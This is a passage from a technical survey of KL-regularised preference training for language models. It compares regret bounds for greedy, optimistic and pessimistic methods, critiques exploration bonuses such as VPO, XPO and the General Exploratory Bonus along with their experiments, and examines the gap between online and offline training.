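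The key assumption is that the best response's reward exceeds every other response's by a fixed margin. A fitted reward model that ranks the wrong response first must then have an error of at least half that margin on some response, so it predicts judges' choices worse than the true reward does by at least a fixed amount. The probability that such a model still fits the sampled comparisons as well as the true reward falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Offline, the expected regret is therefore at most $Ae^{-cn}$ for some constants $A$ and $c$, and reaching a regret of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons instead of $1/\varepsilon$. Online, the expected losses in successive rounds have a finite sum, so total expected regret stays bounded however long training continues.

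Kang's simulations use the same kind of six-response problem. With $\beta$ between 1/3 and 1, online regret per round falls to almost zero before round 100. Offline, an exponential curve fits the decline in regret over 1,000 comparisons better than a curve proportional to $1/n$, explaining 88% of the variation in log regret compared with 66%. The problem was easy by design, because the program searched 47 randomly generated problems for one in which the best response led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. The average lead was 1.9, enough for the best response to win 87% of comparisons with the runner-up.

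As stated, the theorem requires the margin under every reward function in the fitted class, including the wrong ones. Under this condition, two reward functions that differ by less than half the margin on every response must have the same top response. If small steps connect all the functions in a class, as they do when the weights of a neural network can vary continuously, then all of them must have the same top response, and there is nothing left to learn. Kang acknowledges that the class in the simulations violates the condition because it includes a reward function that ties all six responses.

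For any particular true reward, the regret still falls exponentially under the weaker assumption that only the true reward has the margin, because a fit with the wrong top response is still off by at least half the margin on some response's reward. But the decline can be very slow. Suppose a bad response has a reference probability of one in a million, and the fit may give it too high a reward for as long as it is missing from the data. The chance that it is still missing after $n$ comparisons is about $e^{-2n/10^6}$, which halves only every 350,000 comparisons.

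Near-ties between good answers do less damage. If two answers differ by 0.01 in reward, judges prefer the better one 50.25% of the time, and detecting that preference takes about 160,000 direct comparisons, but choosing the worse answer lowers the reward by only 0.01.

Temperature-zero regret also fits a system that ranks a short list of candidates better than it fits a chat model that samples from its trained policy. The chat model's output also depends on the probabilities of lower-ranked responses, which this criterion ignores.

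### What the constants hide

$\beta$ is fixed in the greedy theorems, but their constants grow exponentially as it shrinks. In the running example, where A, B and C are equally likely under the reference policy, C is rarest when its fitted reward is 0 and the others' rewards are 1, which gives it a share of $1/(1+2e^{1/\beta})$. The last column below gives the factor that multiplies $\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)/\varepsilon$ in the offline guarantee when the reference policy generated the data.

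| $\beta$ | C's smallest possible share | Factor in the offline guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 1,800 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 44,000 | 80 billion |
| 0.05 | 1 in 970 million | $8 \times 10^{19}$ |

At $\beta = 1$, C still makes up about one in six responses after a mistaken fit. At $\beta = 0.1$, if both responses in each comparison come from the current policy, C may appear only once in 22,000 comparisons, so the claim that the policy never abandons a response is true only in a formal sense.

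The online algorithm of Wu and colleagues avoids this trap because the reference policy supplies the second response and gives C a third of the time. This exploration works only for responses that the reference policy gives reasonably often. No policy can give a response more than $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ times as often as the reference policy does, which limits the coverage ratio in the running example to 3 for every $\beta$. The exponential factor therefore comes from responses that are rare under the reference policy, which for a language model include almost all possible texts.

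Xie and colleagues' lower bound for passive sampling involves such a response. In their example, at $\beta = 0.01$, a learner can go 134,000 rounds without seeing the better of two responses. Each of these rounds loses about 3/8 of regularised value, for a total of about 50,000. This is consistent with logarithmic regret because the factor $\frac{4}{\beta}e^{2/\beta+1}$ is about $8 \times 10^{89}$ at this $\beta$. The greedy bound is uninformative until the number of rounds exceeds that figure, which is far larger than 134,000.

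Optimism shortens the delay. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses KL-UCB, a method for a bandit with $K$ responses and directly observed rewards. Over a planned $T$ rounds, KL-UCB estimates the reward of a response that has appeared $N(y)$ times by adding $\sqrt{2\log(TK/\delta)/N(y)}$ to its average reward and capping the sum at 1. It then applies the closed form to these estimates. In the two-response example, the rare response keeps an estimate of 1 until it appears, while the common response's estimate falls towards its true reward of 1/2. With $T$ set to a million and $\delta = 0.05$, the common response's estimate reaches 7/8 after about 250 rounds. The difference of 1/8 then exactly offsets the rare response's low reference probability, and the policy gives both responses equally often.

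KL-UCB's regret is of order $(K/\beta)\log^2 T$ when $\beta$ is at least $\sqrt{K/T}$, and of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ when $\beta$ is smaller. Ji and colleagues prove lower bounds of order $(K/\beta)\log T$ and $\sqrt{KT}$ in these two cases, so no method can do much better. Lowering $\beta$ therefore raises the regret only in proportion to $1/\beta$, and only until $\beta$ reaches about $\sqrt{K/T}$.

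*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) finds a similar division for prompts with many possible responses. Greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong enough. Its regret then grows only with powers of $\log T$, and the bound, unlike most bounds for optimistic methods, does not depend explicitly on the eluder dimension. As the penalty weakens and the policy concentrates on fewer responses, added exploration gives the sharper bound.

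### Why pessimism avoids the exponential factor

Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy training needs the exponential factor or a better proof would remove it. The one-in-a-million response from the section on pessimism suggests that some such factor is unavoidable. Suppose the learner considers only two reward functions, the true one, which is 0 everywhere, and one that overrates this response by 1. After 100,000 comparisons, there is an 82% chance that the response has not appeared, in which case both functions fit the data equally well. If the learner picks the wrong one, the greedy policy at $\beta = 0.05$ produces the overrated response almost every time and loses 0.69 of regularised value.

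The example works for any number of comparisons $n$. If the response's reference probability is $1/(2n)$, it is missing from all $n$ comparisons with a probability of about 37%. The wrong fit then makes that response more common than all others combined whenever $n$ is below about $e^{1/\beta}/2$. A guarantee that covers every best-fit reward function therefore needs a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as $e^{1/\beta}$. A different rule for choosing between equally good fits could avoid the mistake, but that rule would be a form of pessimism.

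The formula for the loss shows what pessimism changes. The intermediate policies satisfy

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi^*(y)\,e^{tu(y)/\beta}.$$

If the fitted reward overrates some responses, $u$ is positive there, and the policy moves towards the largest errors at an exponential rate. If the fitted reward is nowhere above the true one, $u$ is never positive, and the policy moves away from the largest errors. The average of $u^2$ under $\pi_t$ is then no greater than its average under $\pi^*$, which gives

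$$J(r^*,\pi^*) - J(r^*,\pi_1) \le \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[u(y)^2\big].$$

The data need to cover only the best policy, and no exponential factor appears.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, turn this advantage into nearly exact rates. Their method subtracts $\sqrt{4\log(2SA/\delta)/N(x,y)}$ from each average reward, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of prompts and responses and $N(x,y)$ is how often the data contain the pair. With $C$ as the largest ratio between the best policy and the reference policy, the loss is, up to logarithmic factors,

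$$\min\left\{\frac{SAC}{\beta n},\; \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\right\},$$

and a matching lower bound holds for every method. The first term is the square of the second divided by $\beta$. The fast rate therefore applies only while the ordinary statistical error is smaller than $\beta$. With one prompt, three equally likely responses and 1,000 observed rewards, $SAC$ is at most 9, and the change comes at a $\beta$ of about 0.095.

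Using preference labels introduces a factor of $e^B$ into the offline bound of Wu, Thareja and colleagues, for rewards between 0 and $B$. XPO's bound grows with the reward range for the same reason. The factor does not depend on $\beta$, so for a range of 3 it is about 20 however weak the penalty is.

### Tasks with several steps

An agent that acts in several steps can build one error on another, because its estimate of an early action depends on its estimates of later ones. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, study this problem for Q-learning, a classical method that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. Each recorded step moves the estimate towards the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state. In their regularised version, KLQ, the value of a state is

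$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},$$

which is the multi-step counterpart of $\beta\log Z(x)$.

Hao and colleagues compare KLQ with a pessimistic version, KLPQ. KLPQ subtracts a bonus that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to a state and action, and it never lets an update lower the estimate it has already reached. For $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, $S$ states and $A$ actions, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes at most the following number of samples, up to logarithmic factors:

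| Method | Samples needed | Exponential factor at $H = 10$, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| KLQ | $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}\,H^8SAC/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | $6 \times 10^{47}$ |
| KLPQ | $H^7SAC/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | none |

Both methods have the fast $1/\varepsilon$ rate, and $C$ again measures coverage of the best policy. Without pessimism, the proof must convert errors under the learned policy into errors under the best one. With $L$ steps left, this conversion introduces a factor of $e^{2L/\beta}$, and these factors multiply to $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$ over all steps. KLPQ's estimates stay below the true values with high probability, so the conversion is unnecessary, as in the single-step case.

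The comparison is between two upper bounds, so it does not prove that KLQ needs that many samples. KLQ also starts every estimate at 0, the lowest possible value, so its estimates are already pessimistic for actions that never appear in the data. Its overestimates come from actions that appear a few times and happen to lead to good states. Raising $\beta$ in proportion to $H^2$ would control the exponential factor, but Hao and colleagues warn that it also changes the objective. With a penalty that strong, the reference policy may already be good enough without any data.

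Better coverage can remove the factor without pessimism. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, studies a learner that can sample any action in any state as often as it likes. For a task with an effective length of $H$ steps and $K$ pairs of states and actions, fitting a model to the samples and optimising it directly takes on the order of

$$\frac{KH^3}{\varepsilon\,\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\}} + KH$$

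samples, and over a wide range of $\varepsilon$ no method can manage with fewer. When $\varepsilon$ is below $\beta$, this is the fast rate, with no exponential factor. The best-fit approach is thus optimal when the learner can get data about everything. Offline training and passive sampling lack that freedom, and it is there that the exponential factor enters.

### Games without pessimism

The same question arises when preferences can be circular and the target is an equilibrium between two policies. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) fits the payoffs of such a game by least squares and computes the equilibrium of the fitted game, with a KL penalty on each player. The method's error shrinks as $1/n$, whereas earlier pessimistic methods guaranteed only $1/\sqrt n$.

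An error in one player's policy changes the other player's best reply, which could amplify the error. In a zero-sum game, however, one player's gain is the other's loss, so these interaction terms cancel when the conditions for the two players are added. This leaves only the payoff errors for pairs in which at least one player follows the equilibrium policy. Hao and colleagues cite this result as a case where the structure of the problem avoids an exponential factor without pessimism.

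The result requires more of the data than the single-policy theorems do, because the dataset must cover the equilibrium policy against every possible rival. If response C is missing, this condition fails unless the payoff model can predict C's results from those of A and B. Zhang and colleagues note that offline learning in zero-sum games requires this kind of coverage, so the requirement is not a weakness specific to their method. But when the data include every rival, few responses are poorly known, and pessimism has little to guard against.

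Two papers from May 2026 extend the approach. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* proves a $1/n$ rate for multi-step games and shows that a practical algorithm achieves the same rate, plus an optimisation error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of iterations. Hao and colleagues observe that exponential factors can accumulate over the steps of such games. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* drops the zero-sum condition, which the cancellation relies on, and argues that the KL penalty alone still keeps learning stable.

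### Rates, constants and targets

At a fixed $\beta$, greedy, optimistic and pessimistic methods can all provably achieve a $1/n$ loss offline or logarithmic regret online, measured by the regularised objective. The $\sqrt T$ bounds for XPO and VPO do not contradict this, since they are upper bounds and the methods may do better. Wu, Yang and colleagues are therefore right that neither correction is necessary for the fast rate.

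The constants in the guarantees for greedy methods grow exponentially in $1/\beta$, while those in the best guarantees for corrected methods in simple bandits grow in proportion to $1/\beta$ and then level off. Examples with rare responses show that at least part of this gap is a real difference in how the methods behave. The gap closes when the penalty is strong or when the data cover every relevant response.

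A third disagreement is over whether to measure regret by the regularised objective or by true reward. In the running example, with $\beta = 1$ and true rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B and C, the best regularised policy gives A only 58% of the time. A learner that follows this policy has no regularised regret, but it earns 0.42 less true reward per round, on average, than one that always gives A. Ji, Zhao and colleagues point out that logarithmic regularised regret need not mean the best possible ordinary regret.

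Someone who cares about true reward has to make $\beta$ small, which removes the fast rate. Let $\pi^\circ$ be any policy to compete with, and let $D = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^\circ\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best regularised value has a true reward at most $\varepsilon + \beta D$ below that of $\pi^\circ$. Keeping $\beta D$ at $\varepsilon$ requires $\beta = \varepsilon/D$. The fast rate of $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ then becomes $D/\varepsilon^2$, which has the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ as the rate without regularisation. For the greedy method, the factor $e^{2/\beta}$ becomes $e^{2D/\varepsilon}$, which is about $10^{26}$ for $D = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

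The choice of target also explains why greedy theorems don't contradict the failures of the KL penalty that Huang and colleagues constructed, which concern true reward at small $\beta$. Kang's theorems also use true reward, but they keep their exponential rate by assuming a margin and counting only the top response. For pairwise comparisons, their online constant still contains a factor of $e^{8B/\beta}$, where $B$ bounds the rewards after they are shifted to average zero under the reference policy.

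Practitioners usually train language models with a $\beta$ well below 1, where the constants in the greedy bounds are enormous. The sharp bounds for corrected methods do not apply directly either, because they grow with the number of possible responses. Other bounds replace this number with a measure of how well the reward model generalises, but nobody has measured this for a large network. The theorems establish that greedy training is safe under a strong penalty or with broad data, and that it can fail when the penalty is weak and rare responses matter. They do not establish which condition better describes a particular training run.

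## Whether exploration bonuses explore, and whether models improve

VPO, XPO and SELM add a bonus to the DPO loss so that training finds good responses that ordinary sampling would miss. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Wendi Li, Changdae Oh and Sharon Li argue that the theory behind these bonuses is flawed. They claim that a bonus equal to the best attainable value has no effect under the usual KL penalty and favours already common responses under related penalties.

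### A condition for optimism

An optimistic learner should give the most encouragement to the responses it has seen least. Li, Oh and Li express this as a condition on derivatives. Let $B$ be the bonus, written as a function of the policy, and let $\pi_s$ be the combination of all the policies that have generated data so far. The bonus is optimistic if

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \pi_s(y \mid x)}\left(\frac{\partial B}{\partial \pi(y \mid x)}\right) < 0.$$

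The inner derivative measures how strongly the bonus pushes on a response's probability. The condition requires this push to weaken as the response becomes more common in past samples. Because nobody can compute $\pi_s$, Li, Oh and Li replace it with the reference policy (the starting model). The condition therefore ignores labels, and a response that the starting model rarely gives counts as unexplored even if judges have compared it a thousand times.

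Their Lemma 3.1 concerns a reward fit with the bonus $J^*(r) = \mathbb{E}_x[\beta \log Z(x)]$, where $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy. The proof replaces the reward with DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so that for each prompt the bonus becomes

$$\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta\log\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \beta\log 1 = 0.$$

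Only the ordinary DPO loss remains, so training gives the same policies with or without the bonus.

### What calibration changes

The proof omits the reward shift $c(x)$, which comparisons cannot determine. With it, the reward is $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + c(x)$, and the attainable value is the average of $c(x)$. The bonus cannot influence the policy whether the shift is set to zero, as in the proof, or left free, so the problem in the lemma is real for any bonus that does not fix the reward level.

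VPO's calibration condition fixes the average shift at $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{cal}}}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$, so the bonus depends on the policy. The table shows this for three policies that fit the data equally well in the running example, with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform calibration policy.

| $\pi(C)$ | Bonus with the shift set to zero | Bonus with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.56 |
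| 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1.03 |

The lemma therefore does not apply to VPO. Li and Yan write VPO's objective with the calibration policy's average reward subtracted, so any shift cancels. SELM subtracts the reference policy's average reward, and Li, Oh and Li acknowledge that this leaves a bonus that depends on the policy.

They also object to VPO's calibration policy, which they treat as an ideal distribution with an average reward of zero, because the losing responses VPO uses in practice do not have this property. But shifting the reward can bring its average to zero under any distribution, so losing responses can serve as the baseline, even though VPO's theorem requires a fixed baseline.

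### Penalties other than the usual KL

The second claim concerns a family of penalties, $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(u)]$ with $u = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, indexed by a number $a$ between 0 and 1. The usual KL penalty, also known as the reverse KL, corresponds to $a = 1$. The forward KL, which averages over the reference policy's responses instead, corresponds to $a = 0$, and the Hellinger distance to $a = 1/2$. With the shift again set to zero, the bonus is

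$$B = \frac{\beta}{a}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u^a\big] - 1\Big).$$

The average of $u$ under the reference policy is always 1, so the bonus is zero at $a = 1$. For smaller $a$, the function $u^a$ is concave, and Jensen's inequality implies that the bonus is largest when the policy equals the reference policy. It therefore pulls the policy back to the starting model. (At $a = 0$ the formula becomes $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log u]$, with the same result.)

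Li, Oh and Li extend this claim to other penalties, including χ². In their proof, they find a point where the bonus has zero slope but do not check whether it is a maximum. For the χ² penalty, the bonus equals $\beta$ times the divergence, which is smallest at the reference policy, so the bonus pushes the policy away from its starting point.

Calibration also reverses the result for the original family. If the average reward under the reference policy is zero, that policy's value is also zero. The best attainable value is then positive unless the reference policy is the best. A bonus calibrated this way always favours moving away from the reference policy.

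### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li, Oh and Li propose the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), which replaces the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a chosen function $u$ of the policy:

$$B_{\text{GEB}} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u f'(u) - f(u)\big].$$

Under the usual KL penalty, this is $\beta$ times the average of $u$, apart from a constant. Any function that falls as $\pi(y \mid x)$ rises satisfies their optimism condition, as long as it stays above $a$. They test functions based on $-\pi$, $1/\pi$ and $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$. All three push down the probabilities of the starting model's responses, more strongly for the more common ones.

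The bonus in XPO and SELM is the special case $u = 1 - \log\pi$. Li, Oh and Li also count the implemented versions of VPO and SE-POPO as special cases, so they criticize the derivations, not the losses used in training. VPO is a borderline case because, if its calibration policy does not depend on the reference policy, the mixed derivative in the optimism condition is zero instead of negative.

The third new function is also close to an old one. For a small probability,

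$$\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi) = \tfrac12\log\frac{2-\pi}{\pi} \approx -\tfrac12\log\pi + \text{constant}.$$

When $\pi$ is the probability of a whole response, it is tiny, so this version of GEB is approximately half the bonus used in XPO and SELM.

### Three rounds of chat training

The main experiment ran three rounds of iterative DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, starting from Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B-SFT. A single reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, was the judge. The table gives win rates over the starting model on held-out prompts, with 64 responses per prompt and the usual KL penalty.

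| Method | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.42% | 73.11% |
| VPO | 78.57% | 71.61% |
| XPO | 79.71% | 72.40% |
| SELM | 77.56% | 74.19% |
| GEB with $-\pi$ | 81.00% | 74.34% |
| GEB with $1/\pi$ | 80.00% | 74.76% |
| GEB with $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ | 79.71% | 74.98% |

VPO scores 0.15 points higher than iterative DPO on one model and 1.5 points lower on the other. The new bonuses gain 1.2 to 2.6 points.

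According to Li, Oh and Li, XPO and SELM implement the same bonus expression, yet XPO leads by 2.2 points on Mistral and SELM leads by 1.8 on Llama. Chance or implementation details can therefore produce gaps as large as the gains from GEB.

The standard deviation across five runs of iterative DPO was 1.3 points on Mistral and 0.9 on Llama. If VPO varies as much as iterative DPO, its 1.5-point deficit is only about 1.2 standard deviations of the difference between two single runs. If the standard deviation is 1 point, detecting a 1-point difference with 80% probability takes about 16 runs of each method.

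The evidence for GEB is stronger because Li, Oh and Li repeated those runs too. On Mistral, the three versions averaged 79.6% to 80.6%, against 77.5% for iterative DPO. On Llama, they averaged 73.9% to 74.6%, against 72.9%. Five of these six comparisons have p-values below 0.05, although only one would remain significant after correction for six tests. All 12 comparisons under the other two penalties also favour GEB, so a small gain is likely. The repeated runs left out VPO, XPO and SELM, so they do not show that GEB is better than these earlier bonuses.

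Part of the gain may come from rejecting losing responses more strongly rather than from exploration. In theory the bonus averages over the reference policy's responses, but in training it covered only the losing response in each pair. Applying it to all responses gave a lower win rate in each of nine comparisons and cut the best version's lead over DPO on Mistral from 2.6 to 1.4 points. Stronger rejection of losing responses was also a possible explanation for VPO's results in summarisation.

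Policies trained with GEB gave more responses that were improbable under the starting model than policies trained with DPO did. But their text was hardly more varied, with distinct four-word sequences making up 84.2% to 84.5% of the total, compared with 84.2% for DPO. Length may account for some of the improbable responses, because Chen and colleagues found that XPO and SE-POPO produced responses about 4% longer than iterative DPO did.

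Chen and colleagues compared these three methods in a separate experiment, also with three rounds of training starting from Llama-3-8B-SFT. On held-out prompts, iterative DPO won 72.37% of comparisons, XPO 73.01% and SE-POPO 73.33%. XPO was slightly ahead of iterative DPO here, but slightly behind it in the experiment by Li, Oh and Li. The differences were larger on AlpacaEval 2, where the length-adjusted win rates were 36.1% for iterative DPO, 38.2% for XPO and 40.1% for SE-POPO. Chen and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are weak evidence about a training method, because the benchmark's judge differs from the one used in training.

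The uncalibrated bonus did badly under the other penalties, as the theory predicts. It scored 1.2 to 3.6 points below DPO in three of four comparisons and 0.6 points above it in the fourth.

### Prompts the starting model rarely solves

Chat prompts are a weak test of exploration because a capable model already gives many acceptable answers. Li, Oh and Li therefore ran a second experiment on mathematics problems. From a set of 17,000, they removed about 5,000 that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved within two attempts. A program checked the answers, and each training pair contained one correct and one wrong response. They measured pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts.

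| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.80% | 57.78% | 23.23% | 56.94% |
| GEB with $-\pi$ | 92.80% | 64.59% | 28.23% | 61.87% |
| GEB with $1/\pi$ | 93.00% | 65.78% | 29.48% | 62.75% |
| GEB with $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ | 92.80% | 64.59% | 29.38% | 62.26% |

These gains of about 5 to 6 points are larger than those on chat prompts, as expected if exploration matters most when good answers are rare. All three versions improve on all three benchmarks. The AIME result is weak evidence on its own, since the competition has 30 problems and a 6-point gain means solving about two more. The gains on the two larger benchmarks are more informative, but Li, Oh and Li report no repeated runs.

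The comparison also omits the starting model's pass@16. DPO could have lowered pass@16 by making the model's answers less varied, in which case GEB's lead would come from preserving variety rather than finding new solutions. The comparison leaves out VPO, XPO and SELM as well, so it is unclear whether these older bonuses would have done as well as GEB.

The filter admits many problems of moderate difficulty, since a problem that the model solves in 30% of attempts has a 49% chance of going unsolved in two. Pairs also require a correct response, so a problem contributes nothing to training until one is available. The experiment therefore tests learning from uncommon successes, not whether a bonus can find answers that are almost never sampled. Li, Oh and Li show that a bonus can do so in a simulated bandit with 1,000 options, where the best option is rare at the start. DPO settled on an inferior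 option, while all three versions of GEB found the best one.

### How many labels exploration saves

Better exploration could also reach the same quality with fewer labels. The largest measured reductions come from methods that estimate uncertainty explicitly. In experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues, double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the quality that passive sampling reached with 30,000. The results are averages over five runs, and the advantage grew with the amount of feedback. Infomax did well early but later fell far behind.

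The tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues found combines the effects of exploration and online training. They also tested a method that retrained the model after every 25,600 labels and one that trained online with randomly chosen pairs. Online training with random pairs is the right control for exploration. They report that choosing pairs by uncertainty improved on it, but the tenfold figure does not show how much of the saving comes from choosing pairs this way.

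The online methods also needed a fix unrelated to exploration. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number to every reward signal because performance otherwise collapsed after a certain amount of training. They also tried updating the policy without a separate reward model, as DPO and its variants do, but could not make this competitive with their online method.

The projected 1,000-fold saving is much less certain. It comes from fitting a curve to win rates and extending it until 1 million labels for the new method match 1 billion for offline RLHF. The offline experiments stopped at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends to 5,000 times as many labels as were tested.

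Uncertainty estimates do not always help when DPO trains directly on the labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from 30 open models and compared rules for choosing one pair per prompt. An AI judge labelled the pairs, which were used to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives improvements over the base model in percentage points. The DPO results are averaged over four benchmarks, and the reward model results are from RewardBench 2.

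| Rule for choosing pairs | Uses uncertainty | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | yes | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | yes | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | yes | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | yes | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | no | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice on both measures. It tends to pair two strong responses, which helps to identify the best one but gives DPO little contrast to learn from. Reversed double Thompson sampling pairs the response that looks best under one randomly drawn reward function with the one that looks worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest plausible chance that one response beats the other. DPO did better with 5,000 to 10,000 labels on pairs chosen by either of these two methods than with 60,000 randomly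 chosen pairs.

That saving comes mostly from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses. Always preferring the response of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one did slightly better for DPO, without any labels or uncertainty estimates. Uncertainty estimates help more clearly in training the reward model, where the fixed Qwen pairing did poorly and DeltaUCB did best. Reward models also needed more labels, about 40,000, to match the results of the full dataset.

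*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found no consistent gain in win rate from active selection in online DPO across four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection also made each cycle of labelling and training about 20 times slower. It did prevent some failures, though. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with one of the judges, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 12.4 points, with large differences between runs, while active selection lowered it by 0.4.

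This result does not contradict the savings found by Dwaracherla and colleagues, because the selection rule was different. The rule here chose the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. A large gap means that the implicit reward already ranks one response well above the other, so the rule does not target uncertainty about the reward.

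### Exploration when a program checks the answer

In mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, exploration only has to find correct ones. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists many bonuses researchers have tried for this. Some reward varied token choices, some add an upper confidence bound to rarely seen final answers, and others reward responses whose meaning or internal representation is new.

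A different approach is to reward a group of $k$ attempts if at least one is correct, as in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025). If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the group succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, whose slope is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. With $k = 8$, a small increase in $p$ raises the group's chance of success about 90 times as much on a problem with a 5% success rate as on one with a 50% rate. Chen, Qin and colleagues report that this method improves exploration and that exploration and exploitation can reinforce each other.

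*Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, 2026) addresses competition between correct solutions to the same problem. Standard group-based training gives equal credit to equally rewarded responses, so if seven correct responses use one approach and one uses another, the common approach gets seven times as much total credit. The paper's method redistributes credit according to how improbable each response is for its length and how often the model solves the problem. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup report higher accuracy and more problems solved under repeated sampling.

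Neither method estimates uncertainty, and both use responses the policy has already sampled. They are more direct evidence for preserving rare successes than for optimism.

A direct test of a novelty bonus was less encouraging. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained two versions of an agent that retrieves paragraphs to answer questions. Both earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and one could earn an extra 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. With 64 attempts per problem, the version with the bonus solved four problems that the starting model could not, but failed three that the starting model could solve. This net gain of one problem was smaller than the gain without the bonus. The test was small, and the bonus could add little because the starting model already tried 40 to 45 different search sequences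 per problem.

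## How much fresh data adds to fixed data

Exploration bonuses improve chat training by a few points at most, but moving from a fixed dataset to responses from the current model often brings a much larger gain. Besides using a newer model's responses, this move may also involve new labels from a judge and a larger quality difference between the two responses in a pair. Experiments that separate these changes show how much ordinary sampling achieves without optimism.

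### The same labels, with and without fresh samples

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared offline and online training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, starting both from the same preference labels. They trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on existing comparisons, then relabelled the data with it and treated its judgements as the truth. Offline training fitted a 770-million-parameter policy directly to these pairs. Online training fitted a preference model of the same size to the pairs, then used it to label new responses from the current policy. The new labels therefore added no information about the larger model's judgements. Both kinds of training used the loss of IPO, the variant of DPO that served as a baseline for VPO.

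Tang and colleagues compared policies trained online and offline at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy that has moved further from that model has had more opportunity to improve. They used four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chat arena, a collection of chatbot comparisons. At a given divergence, online training generally had the higher win rate, and its best win rate was higher on every dataset. They tried several settings for offline training and only one for online training, so tuning did not favour the online method.

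They then tested five possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data include a wider range of responses | Train offline on all the online pairs in random order | Little improvement, except on Chat arena |
| The fixed responses are too poor | Take both responses from the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Policies judge pairs less accurately than preference models do | Compare accuracy with win rate across offline runs | Accuracy hardly predicts the win rate |
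| Losses that contrast two responses work badly offline | Imitate the winning response only | The gap remains, except on Chat arena |
| Larger policies do not need fresh samples | Train policies with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap shrinks slowly |

The test with reordered data is the most informative. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Shuffling them a little does no harm, but shuffling them thoroughly removes much of the advantage. A pair seems to be most useful when the policy learning from it could plausibly have written the responses itself. The result of changing the offline data is consistent with this: pairs helped most when at least one response came from the starting model.

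Tang and colleagues conclude that coverage alone cannot explain the gap. Their test shows that a dataset needs more than the right responses. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' result that DPO needs global coverage, because the shuffled data cover the policies that online training passed through but not every policy that offline training could reach. Coverage may also matter more in larger models. With larger policies, the gap between shuffled and online data was narrower on two of the test's three tasks.

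### Fresh samples without new labels

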